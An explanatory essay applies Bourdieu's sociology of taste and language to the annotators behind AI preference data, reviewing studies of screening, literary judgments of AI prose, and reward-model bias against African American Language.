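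General work pays much less. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters for Google's AI products, started generalists at $16 an hour and "super raters" with specialist knowledge at $21. Workers in countries such as Kenya and Nigeria often earn far less. Annotators' incomes can also be lower than their hourly rates suggest, because projects start and stop at short notice.

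The work itself has changed too. Many experts now write a rubric, which is a list of things that a good answer to a particular request should include or avoid, with points for each. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in May 2025, is a well-documented example. A group of 262 physicians, who between them had practised in 60 countries, wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. A language model then checks an answer against each criterion. If criterion i carries wᵢ points, and cᵢ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the answer's score is

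score = (sum of wᵢcᵢ) / (sum of the positive wᵢ)

Some criteria subtract points, for example for dangerous advice. HealthBench is a test, but developers can also use scores like these as rewards in training.

Rubrics change where taste can enter. Anyone can read a rubric and see whether it awards points for the right dose or for a professional tone, whereas a preference label gives no reason for the choice. Rubric writers also gain influence, because a criterion can affect every answer the model generates for a request, and a preference label compares only two. A rubric may still leave some taste unstated. If an expert writes "explains clearly", what counts as clear depends on the grading model.

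Far less is public about the annotators for current models than about those for the models of 2022. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld details of how the company built its datasets and trained the model. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude 4 described a commitment to fair pay on the platforms that supply its annotators, but did not give the annotators' education or nationality. Laboratories do not usually disclose how many annotators they use, how many labels each group supplies, what score an applicant needs to pass, or how many labels they throw away. Confidentiality agreements stop many annotators from disclosing what they know, and some do not know which company they are working for.

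### Much culture, little money

The Guardian's report began with a technical writer in Texas who was approached by a recruiter about a job as a "writing analyst" and ended up rating AI output. She is a familiar type of annotator. Nearly two-thirds of the workers in Anthropic's 2022 Mechanical Turk pool had degrees. Anthropic paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations and estimated that they could finish at least two such sets an hour, which works out to at least $15 to $19 an hour.

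In Bourdieu's terms, these annotators have much cultural capital and little money. Few belong to a ruling class in any ordinary sense, since they don't own the companies or set the rules they judge by. Their nearest counterparts in his survey are the teachers and artists, who cared more about form than the richer business owners did.

The comparison is loose, however. Bourdieu's teachers had secure jobs and public standing, which contractors lack. In Chan and Goldthorpe's terms, a freelance annotator with a doctorate may rank low in class but high in status, and taste should follow status and education. The former bankers do not fit the pattern, because they have both money and credentials. It is also unclear where to place OpenAI's Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors, since the same dollar wage can be a poor income in Texas and a good one in Manila. Of the 19 who answered the survey, 17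 agreed that the pay was fair.

The surveys also recorded education but not parents' occupations, so a graduate whose mother is a professor looks the same in the data as the first graduate in a family. Companies may ask for degrees because they want expert knowledge, such as a pharmacist's ability to spot a dangerous dose. The published figures do not distinguish such knowledge from taste.

### Categories that come from the client

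If annotators mostly carry out instructions, their own position matters less than that of the people who instruct them. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied this in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* using another of Bourdieu's ideas, symbolic power, which is the authority to impose meanings that people then accept as legitimate and natural.

In the summer of 2019, researchers observed work at two companies that labelled images for computer vision, and interviewed 24 people there and at other firms. The company in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid them $1.70 an hour. The company in Sofia relied on about 60 freelancers, all refugees and migrants from the Middle East. Both practised "impact sourcing", the hiring of poor or vulnerable people for outsourced work.

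One client asked the Sofia team to label faces by sex, age and ethnicity. Its list of ethnicities included Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean and Latino but had no category for people from the Middle East, where nearly all the workers came from. The researchers expected annotators to find such judgments difficult, but the man who ran the project was puzzled by the researchers' questions. He pointed to the client's email and said, "Everything is clear!" When the team was unsure of a label, it asked the client. The founder said the client's interpretation was usually the one that made sense.

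In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked the team to sort vehicles at a petrol station but gave them no categories. The annotators had an unusual chance to decide for themselves, and they disliked it. They argued over whether an SUV was a car and worried about what the client expected. The quality analyst said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most". A reviewer recalled feeling certain of her labels on an earlier project until the client rejected them, and she concluded that she had been wrong.

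Miceli and colleagues argue that annotators accepted both the categories and the client's right to choose them as natural. The reviewer's story supports this, because she changed her mind as well as her labels. Much of the other behaviour has a plainer explanation. A client who pays for a dataset knows what it is for, and a worker can follow instructions for the wage without believing in them. The interviews were in English, which many of the annotators in Sofia spoke only to a limited extent, so "it's easy" may have been all they could comfortably say. The researchers had also deliberately chosen companies with clear hierarchies because they expected power to be easier to see there.

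A client can specify what counts as a van far more completely than what counts as a better paragraph, so annotators who compare answers have more room for personal taste than those who label images. But they may use that freedom to predict the client's wishes. The team in the petrol station example did this, much as one would expect from Coyne's extension model.

### How agreement screening removes dissent

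Employers can strengthen this habit by keeping the annotators who best predict their judgments. In agreement screening, they keep annotators or labels that agree with the researchers or with one another. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, lists both kinds of agreement as standard criteria for choosing annotators. Bai and colleagues describe a common practice in which researchers label a small set of examples, treat those "golden" labels as correct, and mix the examples into every annotator's work. Screening gives annotators a reason to match the researchers, and gives newcomers a reason to match experienced colleagues.

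A pass mark can turn a modest difference in taste into a large difference in who gets hired. Suppose that half of the applicants share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other half agree on 65%. To pass, an applicant must agree with the researchers on at least 15 of 20 test comparisons. About 80% of the like-minded applicants pass, but only 25% of the others, so 77% of those hired share the researchers' taste. If 70% of the like-minded and 20% of the others prefer answer A to answer B, then A gets 45% of the vote among all applicants but 58% among those hired. A reward model trained on the hired group's choices would score A higher, although most applicants preferred B.

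The same test is very good at catching people who don't read the answers, since someone who chose at random would pass only 2% of the time. Companies use such tests for this reason, and without them more careless workers would get through. But an agreement score doesn't show whether a worker was careless or disagreed. When Anthropic's researchers had workers review one another's choices, people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the model's answers on those topics were harder to tell apart. A strict cutoff would have removed some of the most ambitious contributors.

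None of this shows that screening has favoured applicants from a particular class. That would require data on the education or background of the applicants who failed, which OpenAI did not publish for InstructGPT.

Researchers can also keep only the questions on which people agree. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* for TasteBench, a test of whether AI models can recognise good craft. Three human experts compared 250 pairs of items, such as posters, logos, book covers and technical diagrams, and the majority's choice became the correct answer. A pair counted only if at least two of the three experts agreed (the threshold was 60%).

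This rule could not exclude any pair, because when three people choose between two options, at least two must agree. The experts were unanimous on 247 of the 250 pairs, which would be surprising if the pairs had involved contested matters of taste. If experts in general were split 70 to 30 on each pair, three picked at random would all agree only 37% of the time, or on about 92 of 250 pairs.

Most of the agreement probably came from the choice of pairs. The designers had an intended answer for 225 of them, and the experts' verdict matched it every time. Wu and colleagues also found that the better item came first in 95.6% of pairs, so a program could have earned that score by always picking the first item. One that looked for telltale words in the filenames would have scored 91.2%. Even after the researchers shuffled the order, all five AI models they tested matched the experts' answer on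 every pair about books, brands and technology. The models differed only on the visual pairs, where they scored between about 84% and 91%.

TasteBench is a test for models, and its designers did not use it to train one. It shows that "expert" judgments can look like firm knowledge of good taste when the questions were too easy to divide anyone. Wu and colleagues recommend harder, more contested pairs for the next round, and they acknowledge that their agreement rule may discard contested taste. The rule would begin to do so with more experts. If a panel of seven split four to three, agreement would be only 57% and the rule would drop the pair, even though differences in taste are most likely to appear in close splits.

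## Trained writers and general readers judging the same prose

Literary prose divides people more than TasteBench's easy pairs did. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and general readers to compare the same pairs of passages, each with one passage by a person and one by a language model. The two groups often disagreed about which was better. The researchers wanted evidence for a legal dispute over copyright, but we can also use their data to calculate how many trained writers it would take to change a pool's verdict.

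Almost all of the 28 trained readers held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing, at universities such as Iowa, Columbia and New York University. They also wrote the human passages, but none judged their own. The 516 general readers came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. All were college graduates from the United States or Britain whose previous work there had all been accepted.

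The writers and the models both had to imitate one of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang or Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should contain. The 2024 models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 50 passages each, which made 150 pairs.

For a second round, the researchers chose 30 living authors from the list and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen texts. Here, each copy learned to turn a summary of a passage back into the passage. Each copy then wrote one new passage, which the researchers paired with each of three human imitations of the same author, making 90 pairs.

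Three trained readers and about twenty general readers judged the quality of each pair, and as many of each judged which passage was closer to the author's style. None of them knew which passage came from a machine. They made 10,920 judgments in total.

### Preferences before and after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which compare the odds that readers chose an AI passage with the odds that they chose a human one. A ratio below 1 means that they preferred human writing. For prompted text, which came from models without the extra training, the ratio on quality was 0.13 among trained readers and 1.82 among general readers. For fine-tuned text, the ratios were 1.87 and 5.42. Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference for human writing and strengthened the general readers' preference for AI writing.

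These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them, because each judgment entered the analysis twice, once for each passage in the pair. If a share p of readers choose the AI passage, its odds are p / (1 − p) and the human passage's odds are (1 − p) / p. Dividing one by the other gives

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

so the ordinary odds of choosing the AI are the square root of the published figure. On quality, trained readers chose the prompted AI text about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 58% and 70%. The correction matters most for the largest ratios. On style, trained readers' ratio for fine-tuned text was 8.16, which someone might take to mean that they chose the AI 89% of the time. They chose it 74% of the time.

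The fine-tuned result rests on only 30 AI passages, each of which readers compared with several human-written passages. For trained readers, the 95% confidence interval on quality runs from 52% to 64%, so their preference for the fine-tuned text was modest and much weaker than their earlier preference for human writing.

### How few trained readers it takes

Suppose that a company mixes the two kinds of reader in one pool and asks them about prompted AI text. By the pooling formula, the vote is even when the trained readers' share is

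w = (57.4 − 50) / (57.4 − 26.7) = 0.24

If trained readers make up more than 24% of the pool, the majority prefers the human passages. In a pool of 40, the size OpenAI used for InstructGPT, ten trained readers would be enough to reverse the result. Trained readers lean 23 points towards the human text and general readers lean only 7 points the other way, so each trained reader cancels out about three general readers.

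The figure averages three models with very different results. The table gives the share of each group that chose the AI passage on quality, and the share of trained readers at which the vote would be even.

| AI passage | Trained readers | General readers | Trained share for an even vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 1% |
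| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | none |

General readers were evenly split on Gemini's passages, so even a small share of trained readers would decide the majority. For Claude's passages, trained readers would have to make up more than half of the pool to do so. Sampling error alone could put the average anywhere from about 15% to 38%. For the fine-tuned text, no mix of readers reverses the majority. The mix affects only the size of the reward gap, which would be +0.84 with general readers alone and +0.31 with trained readers alone.

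The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of prompted text, kappa was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. That means two trained readers chose the same passage roughly three-quarters of the time, and two general readers about 55% of the time.

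Low agreement could mean that the general readers had varied tastes or that many of them were close to guessing. An average of 57% could arise if 15% of them always chose the AI and the rest chose at random. The researchers favour varied taste, and they did require written reasons and exclude people who rushed. Either way, an employer who screened for agreement would probably lose general readers faster than trained ones, which would unintentionally move the pool's average towards the trained readers' 24%.

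Majority voting can have a similar effect. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the majority verdict on each pair among the same 28 writers and among the same 131 general readers. The writers' majority preferred the human text in 82.7% of prompted pairs, although individual writers chose it only 73% of the time. The general readers' majority preferred it in 44.0%, close to their individual rate. The writers' preference grew under majority voting because they agreed with one another more than the general readers did.

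After fine-tuning, most trained readers preferred the AI's writing in 62.2% of pairs, and most general readers preferred it in 68.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the larger sample of 516 readers, a gap did remain. Since both papers use the same writers and the same design, the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Cliché and the models' default style

One pair of passages retold a scene by the novelist Tony Tulathimutte in which a man comes out to his family and colleagues by email and nobody minds much. GPT-4o's version compared the weeks that followed to an overcooked noodle and ended by explaining that the hero's journey had lacked a villain. All three trained readers chose the human version. Two of them complained about the noodle comparison, and one praised the human writer's restraint.

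To see how general this reaction was, the researchers ran every passage through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted round, trained readers had a 69% chance of choosing a passage that scored near the human end of the scale and a 31% chance of choosing one near the machine end. General readers were slightly more likely to choose a passage near the machine end (56%) than one near the human end (44%). They either did not notice the traits the program detected or somewhat liked them.

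Cliché was one of those traits. A language model listed the clichés in each passage, two of the researchers checked the list separately, and they kept only the phrases both agreed on. The share of a passage's words that were part of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which was indistinguishable from zero. Cliché was therefore part of what trained readers disliked, but a fairly small part of what the researchers could measure. The readers' written comments suggest that over-explanation and the lack of a distinctive voice also mattered.

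Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's safe, polite manner to post-training, the stage that uses preference labels. If they are right, a simple version of the class theory has trouble explaining the result. Annotators for early models were mostly graduates, and some had passed a test of good writing, yet the default style of later models appealed to general readers and put off the people with the most literary training. Perhaps the annotators' taste was closer to ordinary graduates' than to novelists'. Or the style may come from something other than taste, such as a reward model that overrates any answer with obvious signs of polish.

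### Ornate but easy to read

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers, in their written reasons, often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. One, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences. Trained readers' reasons were longer, averaging 126 words against 79, and more often discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the syntax. The difference resembles Bourdieu's contrast between attention to use and attention to form.

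Trained and general readers differed even when the general reader chose the human text. In the second round, trained readers preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of Tulathimutte for its odd voice, which drew heavily on internet culture. A general reader found that passage hard to follow and chose the human version for its simple language.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for patterns like these in five earlier datasets covering 1,471 short stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a separate statistical model to predict preferences from these features. They then grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in the predictions, without using any information about who the readers were.

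Marco and colleagues describe two profiles of readers, which they call "surface-focused" and "holistic". Most lay readers fit the surface-focused profile, giving the most weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Most critics and professional writers fit the holistic profile, giving more weight to themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts of feeling. Literature students were spread across both. These names are somewhat too generous to the experts, since the rhythm of a sentence is as much a surface feature as its length.

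They also report that business students preferred AI stories 58% of the time, literature students 23%, and two groups of literary experts 13% and 2%. These figures exaggerate the effect of expertise because the groups read different stories. The business students compared stories by a small language model with stories by ordinary writers, while the experts compared stories by larger models with those of the novelist Patricio Pron in one dataset and with stories from *The New Yorker* in the other. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by showing trained writers and general readers the same pairs.

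The AI stories that the business students tended to prefer had longer sentences and a wider vocabulary than the human ones, yet scored as easier to read. This combination recalls Bourdieu's cultural goodwill and the appeal of *Rhapsody in Blue*. GPT-4o's prose, which constantly uses similes and explains them, could have a similar appeal. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody recorded the students' social class.

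Simplicity seems to have mattered more in poetry. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery asked people to rate poems by ten poets, from Chaucer to the present day, alongside imitations by ChatGPT. The raters, few of whom read poetry regularly, scored the imitations higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the real poems for nonsense written by a machine.

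The computer scientist Ernest Davis accepted that explanation in a reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), but thought little of the poems. Of the 49 that ChatGPT had not copied, 42 were written in four-line stanzas, and nearly all kept to a plain alternating beat. He also noted that most of the human poets in the experiment were difficult, and that Longfellow or Kipling might have done better against ChatGPT. The experiment had no group of trained readers, so it shows what inexperienced readers like but not whether experts would have disagreed.

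### Literary training or class

The general readers had degrees too, so Chakrabarty and colleagues were comparing graduates who had specialised in writing with graduates who mostly had not. The MFA writers and general readers therefore don't correspond to Bourdieu's cultural elite and everyone else, and the data cannot show how people without degrees would have voted. None of these studies recorded parents' occupations or used income to compare readers. If MFA students tend to come from more cultivated homes than other graduates, their taste could have come from home, from their MFA training or from both.

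The closest parallel in Bourdieu's survey is the split between teachers and artists on one side and business employers on the other, but it is a loose one, because MFA students have chosen a vocation as well as received training. A researcher could separate these influences by comparing people in the same writing programme whose parents had different occupations.

The results are more informative about deference. The instructions were to choose the better-written passage, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness. This impersonal wording should encourage people to choose what cultivated readers would approve of. If the general readers were trying to do that, they failed, at least with GPT-4o's prompted passages, which 62% of them chose and 81% of trained readers rejected. The mention of fluency may also have steered them towards the smoother text. Unlike the Danish respondents, who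 ranked named activities, these readers judged unsigned passages and had no label to defer to.

The critic I. A. Richards came across the same difficulty in the 1920s, when he gave his students thirteen poems without their authors' names. In George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, the students were cool towards a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height, and praised bombast by the minor poet Alfred Noyes. Orwell was sure that most of them would have revered the sonnet if they had known Donne wrote it. People can know which authors rank highest without being able to recognise the qualities that supposedly earned them that rank.

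Deference will probably not lead different pools of annotators to label literary prose the same way, and the choice of annotators should matter a good deal. This may be less true of everyday answers. Most people can tell a formal email from a casual one, so an annotator who wants to choose the more prestigious style can identify it more easily.

### Hume's judges and Bourdieu's reply

A simpler explanation, which many readers will find more plausible, is that the trained writers noticed real faults that the others missed. The philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of this view in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He accepted that beauty depends on human feeling, but thought that some people judge it better than others. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, fine perception, long practice, wide experience of comparing works, and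 no prejudice.

Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and think it good, except that one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap. The cliché count is a little like the key, because the researchers made it without looking at the readers' choices, and it was higher in the sort of text that the trained readers disliked.

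Such a check matters because critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle, defining good art as what true judges approve and true judges as people who can recognise good art. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, replies that Hume could identify good art without relying on the judges' verdict. Chakrabarty and colleagues are open to the same charge, since they chose MFA writers as expert readers partly because they expected good writers to be good readers. The cliché count gives that choice some independent support, but it accounts for only about a sixth of the effect.

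The trained readers' imperfect agreement need not be a problem for a follower of Hume. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the judges' joint verdict sets the standard because it allows for blameless differences, not because the judges all agree. Hume thought a man might prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at either age. If age can excuse a difference in taste, it seems that wanting an easy read after work can too. Davis considers it close to an objective truth that the real Whitman poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation, but still allows that preferring the imitation "may be perfectly reasonable".

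Bourdieu could accept almost all of Hume's story, since he would expect people with more cultural capital to notice things that others miss. He would object to the inference that people who notice more also judge better. The key in the barrel proves that the wine tasted of iron, but not that a taste of iron makes wine worse. Likewise, counting clichés cannot show that cliché is a fault. A familiar phrase may tire someone who reads workshop stories every week but help someone who wants to know what happens next.

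The history of writing programmes partly supports this reply. Chakrabarty and Dhillon draw on the critic Mark McGurl, who traced the slogan "show, don't tell" to American programmes of the 1940s and 1950s and "find your voice" to the following two decades. McGurl connected these rules to changing beliefs about class, gender and work, among other things. The trained readers applied both rules when they praised a strong narrative voice and marked down passages that explained themselves. This history makes it harder to treat their verdict as one that anyone with sharp enough senses would reach, though a follower of Hume can answer that a recent rule may still be a discovery.

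### What the reversal does to each view

The fine-tuning result partly supports Hume. Readers who had rejected GPT-4o's prose came to prefer it once its mannerisms had gone, so they had been responding to something in the text. Trained readers moved 39 points towards the AI between GPT-4o's prompted and fine-tuned passages, while general readers moved only 8, as one would expect if the trained readers had been reacting to faults that the others overlooked. But if those faults were the whole explanation, removing them should have brought the two groups together, and a gap of 12 points on quality remained. Either the fine-tuned passages had other faults that only trained readers noticed, or the two groups liked different things.

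Bourdieu's theory can explain why the trained readers came to prefer the fine-tuned models' prose to imitations by people from their own programmes. The models had learned from authors whom prize juries, critics and universities had already approved, and people who recognise legitimate taste would be expected to choose it even when it comes from a machine. The general readers' choices are harder for the theory to explain. If approved literary prose required a disposition that they lacked, fine-tuning should have made the text less appealing to them, but they chose it even more often. Many of the 30 authors, such as Haruki Murakami and Sally Rooney, are also bestsellers, so the experiment may not have tested prose that is both prestigious and unpopular.

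The writers' comments afterwards are closer to what Bourdieu would predict. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of them and showed them AI passages they had preferred to other writers' work, along with AI passages that had been preferred to their own. Many lost confidence in their judgment. One worried about having looked "primarily for just readability", and several began to value writing for the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the result. Bourdieu argued that a group tends to change its marks of distinction once other people can acquire them, and here it had cost about $81 to imitate a typical author's style.

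A less cynical explanation is that people care who is speaking to them. Nature Asia's summary of Porter and Machery's research describes an experiment in which 696 people rated poems after being told that a person had written them, that an AI had, or nothing about who wrote them. Those who believed that a poem came from an AI rated it lower on 13 qualities, whether or not the belief was true. These were ordinary participants with no literary reputation to protect, so valuing human authorship is not limited to a literary elite.

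## Standard English, dialect and formal vocabulary in preference data

Standard English is much easier to recognise than literary merit, because schools teach it and mark departures from it as mistakes. If annotators defer to any prestigious language, they are likely to defer to Standard English, and a reward model trained on their labels should give the same content a lower score when it is written in a less prestigious variety of English.

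### Legitimate language and over-correction

In *Language and Symbolic Power*, published in English in 1991, Bourdieu extended his theory to speech. He called the variety of a language that schools and other institutions treat as correct the "legitimate language". Its grammar is no better than that of other varieties. In France it grew out of the educated speech of the Paris region, and teachers, grammarians and dictionary-makers turned it into a fixed standard. Bourdieu thought regional languages declined mainly because families' job prospects came to depend on qualifications earned in standard French, which gave parents good reason to want their children to speak it.

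Bourdieu compared conversation to a market in which listeners assign a value to what they hear. They may reward a speaker with respect, a good mark or a job, and the same sentence can earn respect in a village café and ridicule at an interview. People learn from experience how their way of speaking is valued in each setting, and they adjust in advance by switching to more formal speech or saying as little as possible.

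Speakers who are secure in the standard language have more freedom to depart from it. Bourdieu gives the example of a mayor of Pau, in south-western France, who gave a speech in Béarnais, the local language, and won praise in the newspaper for a thoughtful gesture. Nobody would have praised a farmer for speaking Béarnais. The mayor won praise because everyone knew that the mayor also spoke excellent French.

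Bourdieu found an equivalent of cultural goodwill in speech. Lower-middle-class speakers tend to over-correct, aiming for the prestigious form and overshooting, as English speakers do when they say "between you and I". He relied on the American linguist William Labov, who had recorded New Yorkers in the 1960s. Pronouncing the "r" in words like "fourth" carried prestige in New York. Lower-middle-class speakers rarely pronounced it in relaxed conversation, but when Labov asked them to read word lists aloud, they pronounced it more often than upper-middle-class speakers did.

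Bourdieu's theory suggests that annotators will favour standard English even if they don't speak it at home, and that those who feel insecure about their own English may reward formal words that more secure speakers would find excessive. Both ideas are extrapolations, since Bourdieu wrote about people adjusting their own speech, while annotators judge text that a machine has written.

### Reward models and African American Language

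In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of preference in 17 publicly available reward models. They compared standard American English with African American Language, a variety that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It has its own consistent rules. For instance, speakers can leave out "is" in many places where standard English would shorten it to "'s".

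They mainly used RewardBench, a test whose items each have a request, a better answer and a worse answer. Removing items that contained computer code left 1,843. They then used software to rewrite the requests and answers in African American Language, first by applying ten grammar rules and then by changing spellings to reflect pronunciation. A reward model gets an item right when it scores the better answer higher, so the researchers could compare its accuracy on the original and rewritten versions.

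All 17 models were less accurate on the dialect version. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the new errors concerned safety. One model scored a refusal higher when the request was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but scored an answer that supplied a PIN higher when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

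This loss of accuracy means that a language model would get less reliable feedback on conversations in African American Language, even if dialect answers scored no lower on average. It does not show a preference for standard English, because both answers in each of these comparisons were in the same variety. To look for a preference, Mire and colleagues compared the scores of matching texts in the two varieties. They used the machine translations and 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets in African American Language with standard English rewrites.

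The table shows how many of the 17 models gave reliably higher scores to each variety. The last column gives the average of the effect sizes the researchers reported. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. A negative figure means African American Language scored higher.

| Texts compared | Standard English higher | No reliable difference | African American Language higher | Average effect |
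|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated answers | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| Texts written by people | 6 | 2 | 9 | −0.07 |
| Machine-translated answers to a standard request | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Machine-translated answers to a dialect request | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

All the models favoured standard English when the text was machine-translated, but the preference almost vanished with text that people wrote, and more models leaned towards African American Language than against it. The human-written pairs are an imperfect test because they had no requests attached, so the researchers had to give the reward models a blank request. Tweets are also unlike the answers that reward models are trained to score.

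A more serious weakness is that the machine translations only weakly resemble real African American Language. Speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of text from the spelling software at 3 out of 5. Mire and colleagues also ran a program that estimates how closely a text resembles the dialect. Translation raised its estimate for the better answers from 6% to 10%, compared with 39% for the texts that people had written. The models therefore gave the largest penalty to the text that least resembled the dialect, and they may have been penalizing strange English, such as a formal explanation with altered spellings, more than the dialect itself.

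Most of the models did not penalise real, human-written dialect. This counts against an answer Bourdieu could give, that people with a standard education hear any dialect as bad English, so reward models trained on their labels treat dialect features as errors. The training method may also matter. The three models that most favoured the human-written dialect were all trained by direct preference optimisation, although another model trained that way clearly favoured standard English.

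The last two rows of the table concern what Mire and colleagues call steering. Writing the request in dialect made very little difference to how the models scored a dialect answer, even though people often adapt to the speech of the person they are talking to. All 17 models still gave higher scores to the standard answer, and a language model trained on those scores would learn to answer African American Language in standard English.

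This finding also depends on the unnatural translations, and some users may prefer replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. Bourdieu might take this as a sign that speakers of a low-ranked variety accept the ranking, but they could equally well dislike hearing a company's software imitate them. Mire and colleagues also cite research on speakers who switch to standard English before they address a chatbot or voice assistant, because they expect better results. This fits Bourdieu's account of speakers anticipating how their speech will be valued, though the machine's poor performance is reason enough to switch.

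### When the preference changes direction

Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a different test on ten newer reward models, using 1,200 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Each model scored the same correct answer to a problem twice, once with the problem written in standard English and once in African American Language. A reward model that responded only to content would give the answer the same score both times.

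Five of the ten reward models gave the answer a reliably higher score when the problem was in standard English, and three when it was in African American Language. The direction also changed with the subject. Averaged over the models, standard English had an advantage of 0.43 points in programming and no reliable advantage in mathematics, while African American Language was ahead by 0.08 points in logic and 0.14 in planning. All these effects were small. The direction also differed between two reward models that the same developer built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one from its pretrained version and the other from its post-trained version.

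Elle also had the models score single words and word fragments as replies to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Fragments that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those that appeared only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The question is unusual, and "Calculate" would be an odd answer to it, but the result makes it unlikely that reward models simply subtract points for informal words.

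The two studies are compatible because Mire and colleagues mainly changed the answer's language, while Elle changed only the question's. A reward model could favour standard answers without treating dialect questions worse. Still, if annotators had taught reward models a general respect for the legitimate language, we would expect a penalty in the same direction across subjects. Neither study had information about who labelled the training data, so neither could link a model's leaning to its annotators.

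Some of the disadvantage arises before annotators are involved. Elle tested nine pretrained models and found that African American Language was consistently harder for them to predict. The average gap was 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, so the models typically gave each piece of dialect text about 57% of the probability they gave the matching standard text. Pretraining data contain less dialect, partly because developers filter text in ways that favour formal prose. The gap persists in finished models. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91% of the problems in standard English and 88% in African American Language.

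### Race and class in the dialect results

African American Language is a poor stand-in for class. Many Black professionals speak it with family and friends and standard English at work, while most working-class Americans do not speak it. Racial discrimination has kept many Black people out of good schools and well-paid jobs, so the dialect is stigmatized for its association with both race and poverty. A reward model that scores it lower could be reproducing racial prejudice, class prejudice or unfamiliarity with the dialect, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

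Elle comes closest to bringing in class, by comparing dialects with incomes. Language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and users often pay by the token. African American, Appalachian and Chicano English (a variety that many Mexican Americans speak) took more tokens than standard English for the same content, while Indian and Singaporean English took fewer. Elle points out that the varieties that took more tokens roughly match the groups with lower household incomes. But the income figures cover whole racial, national or regional groups, from $56,490 for Black Americans, who stand for all speakers of African American Language, to $166,200 for Indian Americans. A surgeon and a cleaner who speak the same dialect therefore count as equally well off. The comparison cannot show whether class matters once race is held constant, and it covers only six varieties.

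There is some reason to think that race matters in its own right. Mire and colleagues note that people who do not speak African American Language often perceive it as obscene or offensive because of a history of racism, a reaction that class stigma alone would not predict. Studies could separate race from class by including a dialect associated with poorer White speakers, such as Appalachian English, and by comparing African American Language written by people in different occupations. In Elle's test of single words, Appalachian English words scored higher than standard ones, as African American Language words did, but by a smaller margin. The test with full problems did not include Appalachian English.

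### Direct evidence on class

Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025), in *The AI Gap*, measured social position in a survey of 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States. They collected 6,482 requests that these people had typed into chatbots. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder from least to most privileged. The researchers treated rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper. The survey also asked about education and parents' occupations, but the published comparisons use the ladder, so "class" here means where people think they stand.

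| Feature of the requests | Lower | Middle | Upper | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | Yes, lower against upper |
| Concreteness of the words (1 to 5) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 | Yes, upper against the others |
| Contain a greeting or thanks (%) | 6.3 | 5.1 | 4.3 | No |
| Contain technical jargon (%) | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.9 | No |

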